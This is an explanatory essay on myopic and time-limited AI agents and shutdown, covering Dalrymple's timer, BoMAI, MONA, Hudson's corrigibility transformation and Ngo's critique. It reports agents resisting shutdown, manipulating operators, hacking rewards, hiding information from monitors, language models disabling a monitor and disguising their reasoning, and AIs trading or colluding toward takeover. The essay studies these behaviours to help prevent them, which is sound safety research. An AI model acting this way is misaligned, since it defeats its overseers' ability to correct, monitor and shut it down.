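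The timer's penalty reverses this incentive. Near the end, the robot can gain one parcel from another timestep but would lose 100,000 points if the deadline passed in the meantime. A chance of slightly more than 1 in 100,000 that this will happen is enough to make it stop, so an unreliable clock makes it finish early. However, if the penalty lasts only one timestep, a robot that has already incurred it loses nothing more by continuing. Dalrymple allows the penalty stage to be any length, and a longer one would give a late robot a continuing reason to switch off.

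Doubt about whether shutdown has worked is harder to deal with. Another commenter imagined an agent that expects to be unsure whether it has really shut down. It might arrange to keep some control over the world afterwards, so that the shutdown could be completed if it had failed. The sorting robot, for example, could build a second machine to watch it and cut its power. To be reliable, that machine would have to outlast the robot and withstand interference from people. The robot's aim of being off would then have led it to acquire lasting influence, which the deadline was supposed to make pointless.

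Dalrymple replied that an agent doesn't need insurance if it has a way of shutting down that is certain to work, and that his theorem already assumes it has one. He allowed that the assumption might have to be slightly stronger. It would say that for every action, there is another that has the same effect on the outside world and is also certain to shut the agent down. The agent would then never have to choose between working and shutting down.

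The commenter doubted that any such policy exists, citing Cromwell's rule, the statistical maxim that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a matter of fact. Dalrymple had conceded that cosmic rays can corrupt a computer's memory, and that a sophisticated agent might infer that none of its actions is perfectly reliable. But he thought that a model-free agent, which learns which actions earn reward without learning how the world works, would probably never see evidence of this unreliability.

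He also guessed that a small probability of failure, ε, would not give the agent enough reason to build a successor to guard against it, as long as designers didn't demand a reliability 1 − 1/C greater than 1 − ε. If such failures can happen, the same algebra gives a weaker version of the theorem, in which the robot is still running at the deadline with probability at most ε + 1/C.

The guess about insurance is less secure, because a perfect backup could be worth as much to the robot as the entire task. The backup would save the robot ε × C × τ × (M − m) on average, and Dalrymple's condition allows ε × C to be as high as 1. The table shows this for the robot with 100 timesteps.

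| C | Penalty | Minimum probability of shutdown, if the off switch never fails | Parcels the robot would give up for a perfect backup, if the switch fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.99% | all 99 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.999% | all 99 |

At C = 10,000 the design still satisfies Dalrymple's condition, yet the robot would abandon its whole task to build the backup. For safety, C needs to be well below 1/ε. A larger penalty gives the robot a stronger incentive to be off, but also makes it willing to do more to ensure that it is.

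The commenter added that the agent may give up nothing by taking out insurance. If the robot finishes its parcels with half a day left, it has no better use for the time, and even a minute improvement in its chance of shutting down is worth having. The commenter suggested combining the timer with satisficing, in which an agent accepts a result that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. Dalrymple agreed that this was promising and proposed that an agent which had reached its maximum should then minimise something like its energy use. This would help only if the agent counted its existing chance of shutdown as good enough. A strict maximiser would set up the backup as part of reaching its maximum, and only then reduce its energy use.

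Another objection was that the agent might refuse to stop because it assigned a small probability to building a time machine and improving its past rewards. Dalrymple answered that the most it could gain was τ × (M − m), while it would lose C times as much by staying on. He also pointed out that every reinforcement-learning algorithm he knew of treats past reward as fixed. He had no such answer to the possibility that longer-lived agents would pay a time-bounded agent to serve their long-term ends. Commenters also noted that a time-bounded agent might create successors with no deadline.

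### The boxed episodic agent

Dalrymple's robot can act on the whole world while it runs. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combined a limited horizon with a physical barrier. They wanted to stop a very capable agent from seizing power to control its own reward. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is episodically myopic.

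BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each timestep it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining timestep. Each episode also has a time limit.

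BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. A plan to seize power outside might succeed, but too late to increase BoMAI's reward. A deadline only limits the agent's goals to what happens before a certain moment, while the box also keeps its actions from affecting the outside world until that moment has passed.

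However, the door button is a kind of shutdown button, and BoMAI has a reason to stop the operator from pressing it. If BoMAI expects a reward of 0.8 per timestep with 50 timesteps left, a press would reduce its expected reward by 40. It can argue, flatter or make promises to keep the operator in the room. So the box limits button manipulation to text aimed at one person, but doesn't remove it.

Cohen and colleagues consider a worse case, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets high rewards. They think such a threat would lack credibility, because BoMAI can do damage only through the operator, who could prevent it by doing nothing once outside. Doing nothing would be hard for the operator, who has to go home eventually and may not know which of his actions would do the damage.

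BoMAI also has to learn that outside influence is useless, and its experience may not be enough to teach it this. The operator types each reward, and the computer stores it in memory. BoMAI might suspect that the stored number counts rather than the typed one. In that case, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process that later altered the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything BoMAI has seen, so its choice between them depends on how probable it initially thought each was.

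The designers therefore make BoMAI favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra cell of memory multiplies a theory's initial probability by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, ten extra cells make a theory about a thousand times less probable, and with β = 1/10, ten billion times. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that models outside events as they happen. The main theorem is that BoMAI will eventually use only theories on which its rewards don't depend on its influence outside, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

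The result has several assumptions:

- The true theory of the world is among those that BoMAI considers. This makes the algorithm wildly impractical, since BoMAI has to simulate the entire world many times over.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory on which outside influence matters needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The room really does keep information in.

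The assumption about memory is the least familiar, and the evidence for it is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) found the smallest neural network that scored above average on each of ten simulated tasks. The network's widest layer ranged from 8 units, for a task whose state took three numbers to describe, to 1,600 units, for one whose state took 24. But another task with 24 numbers needed only 400 units, so the size of the state wasn't the only factor. Cohen and his colleagues regard the data as preliminary. A more relevant test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the world contains the room.

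The guarantee also applies only eventually, and BoMAI could be dangerous before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes could teach it this directly. The mentor steps in less and less often, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. An agent that cares about only one episode can therefore still be competent within it.

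BoMAI plans with its most probable theory. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests that this might also spare it from uncertainty about which timestep it is in. A commenter replied that this would help only with possibilities the agent considers unlikely. If it thought it was probably in a simulation, it would act on that belief. The same limit would apply to doubts about shutdown. BoMAI would ignore the possibility of a faulty off switch if only less probable theories included it, but would take it into account if its most probable theory gave the switch a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

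### Whether the pessimism comes from infinite horizons

In a reply to Dalrymple, one commenter complained that people in AI alignment believe nobody knows how to build myopic or corrigible agents, even though practitioners build both all the time. They blamed this partly on theoretical models that define an advanced agent as having an infinite horizon, so that an agent made myopic no longer fits the definition. They thought people who worked with mathematical models often found an easy fix, while those who reasoned in words usually didn't.

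The commenter is right that limited horizons are ordinary. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* includes finite-horizon planners among the standard kinds of agent and gives the example of a doctor who plans one stage of testing and one of treatment. Dalrymple cites some well-known pessimistic results that do assume an infinite horizon. In these theorems, by the researcher Alex Turner, optimal agents with randomly chosen rewards tend to avoid shutdown. The theorems also assume that the reward function never changes.

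But the systems that practitioners build are often easy to switch off for another reason. MuZero, for example, has no information about shutdown. The ease of switching off such systems is therefore weak evidence about agents that understand what the button does and have hours of work left. Infinite horizons also can't explain all of the pessimism. Thornley's Third Theorem makes no assumption about how long an agent will live, and his fact-finding agent gives up 50 facts to avoid shutdown even though it lives for only two timesteps.

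The same commenter also said that you can always break a safety scheme by inventing an environment in which it fails. This is a fair complaint about examples that involve time machines, but less fair about an agent that protects itself from an early press of the shutdown button, because that example only requires a person who wants to switch the agent off before it has finished.

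## The view that short-sighted agents can be useful if others judge the long term

An agent with a deadline can still plan until its time runs out, and its plans can include keeping people away from the shutdown button. Another proposal is to make the agent maximize only its score for the current action, and to have someone with more foresight set that score. Suppose a conveyor belt will jam tomorrow unless the sorting robot spends a minute repairing it. With γ = 0, the robot won't make the repair, because the repair sorts no parcels now. But if a supervisor who understands conveyor belts immediately awards ten points for the repair, the robot will make it without considering tomorrow.

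### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would object to if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step. Multi-step hacks include at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. Wedging the control-room door is part of a multi-step hack, because the robot gains nothing from the wedge until it sorts the extra parcels.

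Multi-step hacks can be very hard to recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move (Move 37) that top players took for a blunder and understood only after the game. Go has an unambiguous score, so a baffling move that leads to a win is a good one. If the score can be wrong, a baffling strategy might be exploiting the error, and people may not be able to tell. MONA is therefore designed to limit the agent to strategies whose purpose an overseer can understand.

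Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, up to the end of the episode. MONA trains it to maximise only

rₜ + Aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is the non-myopic approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. For the robot, sorting a parcel might earn r = 1 and A = 0, while repairing the belt earns r = 0 and A = 10, so it repairs the belt. The overseer must base the approval on a prediction, never on what happened after the action. The overseer could be a person or a model of people's judgements. It could also be a research team or prediction market, since training can wait for the answer.

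Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which parts of the future each kind of agent has a reason to control. An agent has a "control incentive" on some feature of the world if it could score higher by controlling that feature directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the feature, to something that counts towards its score.

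Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. The agent's objective includes the reward from each state, so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent's action affects the same states, but its objective includes only the immediate reward and the approval, and later states affect neither. The agent therefore has a control incentive only on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

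A robot trained to be optimal in this sense would have no reason of its own to care whether it will be running in an hour, but it would have a reason to do whatever earns approval. If the overseer judged each action by the number of parcels the robot would go on to sort, wedging the door would score well, so the robot would do it. MONA therefore protects the shutdown button only if the overseer doesn't approve of tampering with it. The theorem also concerns what training rewards, so Farquhar and colleagues caution that an agent could still pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage.

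MONA doesn't limit the agent to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn after the agent's action, the agent will earn at least as much on average as the expert. This is because the agent picks the best action at every step, while the expert might not. With perfect approval, it would do as well as any agent could.

### Three experiments

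The experiments compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. The difference is whether the reward for a later step also reinforces earlier steps.

In the test-driven development experiment, an agent influences its own evaluation. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases, then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The score for the code depends mainly on the share of these tests that it passes, so the agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. (The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

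After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward, but MONA produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried trivial tests during training. These tests made the second step, writing the code, easier, but that did not reinforce the MONA agent for using them.

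The loan experiment is about hidden communication. An agent summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones is always correct, while deciding by whether income exceeds expenses is correct 70% of the time. Correct decisions score 1 and wrong ones −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

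The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored far higher, with almost no penalties from the monitor, by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary. When a Welsh teacher's income slightly exceeded her expenses, the ordinary agent described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it warned of an "extremely low margin". Changing applicants' nationalities while keeping the correct decisions the same greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not affect the MONA agent's.

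Neither experiment needed much foresight. Each task had two steps, and the model could already write reasonable tests and summaries. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. So these experiments are good evidence that short-sighted training can prevent a hack, but weak evidence that approval can replace an agent's own foresight.

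The camera gridworld is a better test of foresight, and the closest of the three to the shutdown problem. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box and stop. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both boxes, in effect preventing its own shutdown to earn another point.

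For the approval, the researchers calculated how valuable each position would be to an agent that behaved as intended. They then varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps of reward that count when the agent chooses an action:

- With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. It became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew.
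- With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which it performed well and didn't hack.
- With no approval at all, it needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.
- When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could have a longer horizon without hacking.

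Designers could use the last result to choose a safe horizon if they knew how complicated the easiest hack was, but usually they won't.

The contrast was just as sharp for agents based on neural networks. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the original team's published data that ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent hacked 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA training to an agent that always hacked, and the agent stopped hacking.

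They could not prove that a given horizon rules out hacks of a given length. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to bring immediate reward, and then be close enough to the hack's final reward to complete it. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee a higher total reward. They give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

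### Where MONA stops working

The hacks return if approval depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent soon learned again to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, because this influenced the copy.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of constructing approval by safety. One of the safest is to ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task themselves. This excludes good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out, so Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer to ask how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Traders in a prediction market could recognise cleverer plans, but if they spotted a hidden nationality, they might bet on a high score without telling anyone it was a hack.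 Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, and waiting for the real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

In practice, developers would often have to approximate an overseer's judgement with a trained model. Heath tried this in the camera gridworld, using one simple model to predict whether the agent would behave as intended and another to predict whether it would hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's results come from single runs. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to hack, so this result is stronger evidence that learning from approximate approval is difficult than that it is safe.

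MONA also doesn't address hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent could also use a single step to send a message persuading a supervisor not to press the shutdown button, and a MONA agent has a control incentive on her approval of that message. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps that are small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in any one step. They don't know how small that would be for an agent far more capable than humans.

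MONA also limits performance. A MONA agent would struggle to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, because no human overseer would have foreseen the move's value. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could probably still detect and correct. They would consider it where even a low rate of disguised failures is intolerable.

### The corrigibility transformation

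An overseer can withhold approval from button manipulation only if she recognises it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to remove the incentive for manipulation without relying on anyone to recognise it. The method turns almost any goal into a corrigible one, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or other changes to its goal that people request through a designated channel. The agent is again myopic, but its score comes from its own predictions instead of a human's.

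Making the agent myopic is not enough to stop it from preventing shutdown. Suppose that developers set γ to 0 and immediately reward each action with the total discounted reward that it would lead to under the original goal. Actions that prevent shutdown would lead to more reward under that goal, so they earn more immediate reward. The agent therefore still prevents shutdown, but for immediate reward rather than future rewards.

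Hudson's remedy has three parts:

1. Let the agent refuse any request at no cost. Every action then comes in two versions, one that refuses requests and one that accepts them.
2. Score both versions as if the agent had refused.
3. Add a small bonus, δ, to the version that accepts.

If Q(a, refuse) is the long-run reward that action a would earn under the original goal if the agent refused requests, then the scores are:

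- Refusing: Q(a, refuse)
- Accepting: Q(a, refuse) + δ

An agent that can refuse shutdown without losing anything would waste time on other forms of manipulation, such as wedging a door to stop someone from pressing a button it can ignore. Scoring both versions alike then removes the advantage of refusing, and the bonus makes the agent prefer to accept.

In Hudson's gridworld, an agent has to cross a tile to reach a target. The tile usually sends a shutdown request, but the agent can make a detour to push a button that disables it. In the experiments, the target is worth 32, the original γ is 0.95, the tile sends a request 90% of the time and δ is 8. The table treats each route as one choice and assumes that the direct route takes ten steps and the route with the detour takes fourteen.

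| Choice | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Go directly, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Disable the tile, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Disable the tile, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

With the original goal, the agent does best to go directly and refuse to shut down. If developers only took away its ability to refuse, it would do best to disable the tile. If they offered a large reward for shutting down, it would have a reason to keep stepping on the tile until a request came. After the transformation, it does best to go directly and accept. It earns the bonus for choosing to accept whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

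Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible as long as the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Until someone sends a request, the agent performs as well by the original goal as it would without the transformation. This assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. The agent also receives its score after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise that score by tampering with its goal or the evaluation.

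The proof has an important gap because it doesn't rule out manipulation that leaves the agent's score unchanged. For instance, the robot with the empty crate would score the same for leaving it by the wall as against the control-room door, so it might block the door by chance. Hudson notes that designers must ensure that disrupting the channel always lowers the agent's score at least slightly. Even that wouldn't help if the crate's quickest route led to the door, because the robot would block the door to save time. The agent may also do serious damage before anyone sends a request.

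An agent could get around its own corrigibility by building another agent that isn't corrigible. Hudson extends the transformation to penalise this, but the extension assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but a capable agent might find other ways to create an incorrigible agent.

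### What Hudson's experiments found

Hudson trained each kind of gridworld agent 64 times. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one version of the gridworld and 92% in another, about the maximum possible when the tile sends a request 90% of the time. No other method exceeded 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse requests pushed the disabling button in 63% and 80% of tests, as expected from the table. When no request could arrive through the designated channel, all the transformed agents reached the target.

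A second gridworld tested goal changes instead of shutdown. The agent earned points for picking any fruit, but picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to picking only ripe ones. Transformed agents accepted the change in 95% to 98% of tests, compared with about 5% for ordinary agents. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided the supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

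*Defining corrigible and useful goals*, an online post about the method, calls the gridworld evidence preliminary. The later language-model experiment is less artificial but harder to interpret. Hudson gave three models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down before their code ran if it detected that they intended to cheat. The models could disable the monitor by writing a short file.

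The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the prompt told them to pass the tests without getting caught, and 1% of the time when it described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% of cases to 0.1%, but the models cheated about as often as before.

However, the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but "without actually disabling the monitor". A model that only follows instructions would behave the same way, and Hudson didn't test a prompt that only forbade disabling it. The fall in disguised reasoning is better evidence that the models understood the goal, although nearly all of the disguise came from Kimi-K2.5. Hudson hasn't yet trained a language model on a transformed goal, but expects training to instil the goal more robustly than a prompt does.

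### Ngo's objection to far-sighted evaluation

Both methods put long-term consequences into an immediate score. In *Arguments against myopic training*, a 2020 essay that Farquhar and colleagues cite, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that this brings back the dangers of far-sighted training. If an evaluator scores actions by their long-run effects, an agent that works out those effects will score better. Training therefore encourages the same long-term planning as far-sighted training, and whether the agent still has short-sighted goals is a separate question.

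Ngo supports this with an equation. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking action a in state s. A far-sighted agent has the same best actions as the myopic one if its reward for moving to state s′ is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

For example, suppose sorting a parcel always earns an approval of 10 and γ = 0.9. The equivalent reward is then 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 point per parcel. So every form of myopic training has a far-sighted counterpart that encourages the same behaviour.

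The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that approval is as dangerous as the rewards people ordinarily use. The subtracted term cancels whatever the agent would gain by reaching a state where approval is easier to earn. In the loan experiment, hiding the nationality makes a higher score available at the next step, but the equivalent reward would deduct that gain in advance. A far-sighted agent trained on this reward would therefore have no more reason to hide the nationality than a MONA agent. The equation does show that a short horizon gives no protection if the approval itself favours a dangerous plan.

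Ngo's argument about manipulation is harder to answer. A myopic agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda in her prediction may influence her, and she may reward the paragraph that leads to it. If she predicts it only roughly, she may avoid the influence but be unable to reward plans that depend on details. In Ngo's example of building a rocket, she would need to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will require. He doubts that her predictions could be good enough for building rockets and still too vague to reproduce the manipulation.

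Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, replied that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, but small errors in approval are unlikely to. He argued that a supervisor who saw an agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries would disapprove, even if she had not planned for it. Ngo answered that she could penalise this just as well in ordinary training. They came to agree that much depended on whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah also expected that methods for amplifying human judgement would make the supervisor more capable than the agent, and so able to give such feedback.

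Shah can use the MONA experiments to give a good reply about penalties. In the loan experiment, both agents had the same monitor, with the same blind spot. The ordinary agent learned to exploit the blind spot, while the MONA agent had no incentive to look for it. So short-sighted training can help when a supervisor fails to notice a problem and therefore can't penalise it.

The results on manipulation are closer to what Ngo feared. When a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the agent got detailed feedback about the consequences of its summaries, and the hack returned. With Heath's rough predictions, the agent didn't hack but learned very little. In the camera gridworld, the agent was both safe and competent when approval was accurate, but the researchers could calculate that approval because they already knew how to solve the task. None of the experiments shows that an overseer can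 give good enough approval for a task she doesn't know how to do.

Hudson largely accepts Ngo's point and starts from the observation that a myopic agent rewarded for long-run value will act like a far-sighted one. The transformation then removes the agent's incentive to resist the designated channel. The agent makes its own predictions, so humans don't have to foresee the value of Move 37, but they also don't filter out harmful plans. If the original goal favours deceiving customers or seizing a neighbouring warehouse to sort more parcels, so does the transformed one, until someone sends a request to stop.

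The transformation also protects only the channels that designers designate. In Hudson's shutdown gridworld, a second tile could switch the agent off through an unauthorised channel, and the agent was meant to disable that tile before continuing. This makes sense if the unauthorised request comes from a thief. But a robot with this goal would also have a reason to stop its supervisor from cutting the power at the wall, unless its designers had designated the power supply as a channel.

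## The view that short-sighted agents will still act for the long term

MONA and Hudson's transformation both assume that a myopic agent won't give up anything now to improve a later step. But an agent that cares only about the present might still conclude that it benefits now from helping the agents that come after it, for example by stopping people from switching them off.

*Open Problems with Myopia* introduces this possibility with a game in which an agent can press a button in each episode. Pressing it earns 1 point in that episode and loses 10 in the next. Designers want the agent to press this button, which is not a shutdown button, because an agent that cares only about the current episode should always take the point. An agent that doesn't press it gives up a point to benefit its successor in the next episode. Such an agent might also give up reward to protect a shutdown button,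 or hide its real goals during training so that it can act on them later.

The sorting robot could face the same choice over its shutdown button. Suppose it cares only about the current shift, so that Monday's robot and Tuesday's robot are in effect separate agents. In the last minute of Monday's shift, it can sort one more parcel or jam the control-room door. Jamming the door would keep the supervisor away from the button for all of Tuesday, which would let Tuesday's robot sort ten more parcels on average. Monday's robot gains nothing from jamming the door, so it seems it should sort the parcel.

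### Cooperation with past and future selves

Superrationality is the idea that agents who reason alike should choose on the assumption that they will all choose the same way. Monday's robot and Tuesday's robot run the same program, so Tuesday's robot might think that if it jams the door for Wednesday's robot, then Monday's robot probably jammed the door for it. It would then have gained ten parcels and lost one.

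The numbers are the same in the original game. If every agent presses the button, each gains 1 point and loses 10 because of its predecessor, for a total of −9. If none of them presses it, each gets 0. Leaving the button alone therefore seems to be worth 9 points to each agent, even though none of them cares about the others. (The first agent is an exception, because it has no predecessor.)

This reasoning needs an unusual decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they bring about, and nothing the robot does on Tuesday can change what happened on Monday. The robot will jam the door only if it treats its choice as evidence about Monday's choice, or chooses as though it were deciding for every copy of its program. Treating the choice as evidence fails if the robot can see whether Monday's robot jammed the door, because its own choice then gives it no new evidence.

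However, an agent's beliefs might lead it to cooperate even if its method of planning is conventional. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) compares two kinds of agent that both update their beliefs correctly and plan optimally. One treats its own choices as separate from how the world works. The other allows that it may share some of its reasoning with other agents, because they have parts in common or have found the same solution to a similar problem. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, defecting is always better for the individual, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first agent defects and the second cooperates. So to rule out superrational cooperation, developers would also need to know what an agent believes about its resemblance to its successors.

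### Uncertainty about the time

A causal decision theorist can also end up helping later agents if it doesn't know what time it is. Suppose that pressing the button in the game still earns 1 point now, but costs 10 points to every agent after timestep 1,000. That includes the agent that presses it, if it is already past that point. If the agent assigns probability p to being past timestep 1,000, a press is worth on average

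1 − 10p

Pressing the button gains the agent half a point at p = 5% and loses it a point at p = 20%. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past timestep 1,000 will therefore leave the button alone, purely for its own reward. If it is in fact at timestep 3, only later agents benefit from that choice.

Similarly, suppose that supervisors start using the robot's shutdown button only after its thousandth shift. The robot can permanently disable the button in any shift. Doing so takes as long as sorting one parcel, and in a shift after the thousandth it would let the robot sort ten parcels that it otherwise couldn't. A robot that knows it is in its third shift has no reason to disable the button, but a robot that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past its thousandth shift will do so.

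A reliable clock would solve this problem, but an agent with one could still be unsure whether it was in training or in real use. It might then behave well in case it was in training, even if it would prefer to misbehave in real use.

An agent's uncertainty about which agent it is can have a similar effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, in a prisoner's dilemma with a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions. They get 1 each if both cooperate and −1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Because of the possible swap, a single defection gives each of them 0.5 on average. Alice therefore does better by cooperating whether Bob cooperates (1 instead of 0.5) or defects (0.5 instead of −1), and the same is true for Bob.

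An agent might also suspect that it is a simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), one player decides what to do by simulating the other many times. The other player is a causal decision theorist that can't tell whether it is real or simulated. With enough simulations and a suitable rule for assigning probabilities to being simulated, its only consistent policy is to always cooperate.

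That result requires the simulated player to care about the real player's reward, so a myopic agent that cares only about its own reward won't cooperate just because it thinks it is a simulation. But it might cooperate if it thought that whoever was running the simulation would reward it for doing so.

### Paying to exist

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger tosses a coin, tells you it landed tails and asks you for £100. If it had landed heads, he would have given you £10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, yet people disposed to pay do better on average.

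*Open Problems with Myopia* adapts this to myopic agents with two buttons. The STOP button ends the game and earns 1 point. The DEFERENCE button costs the agent 1 point and gives 10 points to the agent from the previous episode. An agent that already exists seems to do best by pressing STOP. But the agent might be a simulation that its predecessor is using to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE makes it more likely to exist. The predecessor might not need a simulation if it could predict its successor's choice by reasoning.

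Suppose that on Tuesday the sorting robot can add ten parcels to Monday's final count by giving up one from Tuesday's. Monday's robot then has a selfish reason to keep Tuesday's robot running, if it expects Tuesday's robot to make this trade. But by Tuesday the robot is already running and gains nothing from the trade, so a robot that follows causal decision theory would keep its parcel. If Monday's robot foresaw this, it would leave the control-room door alone.

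Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) raises the same question about AIs that care only about how strongly training reinforces their current action. A single action could hardly be enough to seize control of the training system, but several together could be. Once the last action gave the AI control of the reward, it could reward the earlier ones, although it would have no selfish reason to.

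In theory, reinforcement learning favours agents that follow causal decision theory and so wouldn't reward their earlier actions. Redwood Research points out that doing so would take almost no sacrifice by then, so a slight concern for the other actions might be enough. So might a habit of making deals that benefit both sides and require little of either. But when choosing each action, the AI would prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to its other actions. Redwood Research considers such cooperation quite plausible, but thinks it would require the AI to do some complicated bargaining between its own actions.

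### Trade with longer-lived agents

A short-sighted agent with an ordinary decision theory and no uncertainty about its situation can still act for the long term if someone offers it something it wants now in return. John Wentworth raised this objection to Dalrymple's shutdown timer. He imagined a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry and builds a second AI to gather resources for years. The robot offers those future resources to another agent in exchange for help with the laundry now.

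In the warehouse, a longer-lived agent might want the sorting robot to stay on tomorrow, and offer to sort ten parcels today if the robot spends a minute jamming the door for tomorrow. The robot doesn't care about tomorrow, but it gains a net nine parcels today by accepting.

Timing limits this kind of trade. If the other agent does its part first, a robot with γ = 0 has no reason to do its own part at a later step. If the robot acts first, anything it receives later is worthless to it. It can therefore trade only if it receives its return in the same step as it acts, whereas a robot that cares about its whole shift has hours to act and collect. Wentworth's robot gets around the problem by building another AI to deliver what it has promised.

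The trading partner doesn't have to live long either. In the discussion of Dalrymple's timer, a commenter suggested that short-lived agents with overlapping lives could trade with each other in a way that made the whole network seek power over the long term.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) applies the idea to AIs that want only a high reward for their current task. Satisfying these AIs takes few resources, so bribing them does too. An AI with long-term goals could promise them reward in return for help in taking control from the developers. If the takeover looked likely to succeed, they would have reason to believe the promise, because keeping it would take so few resources.

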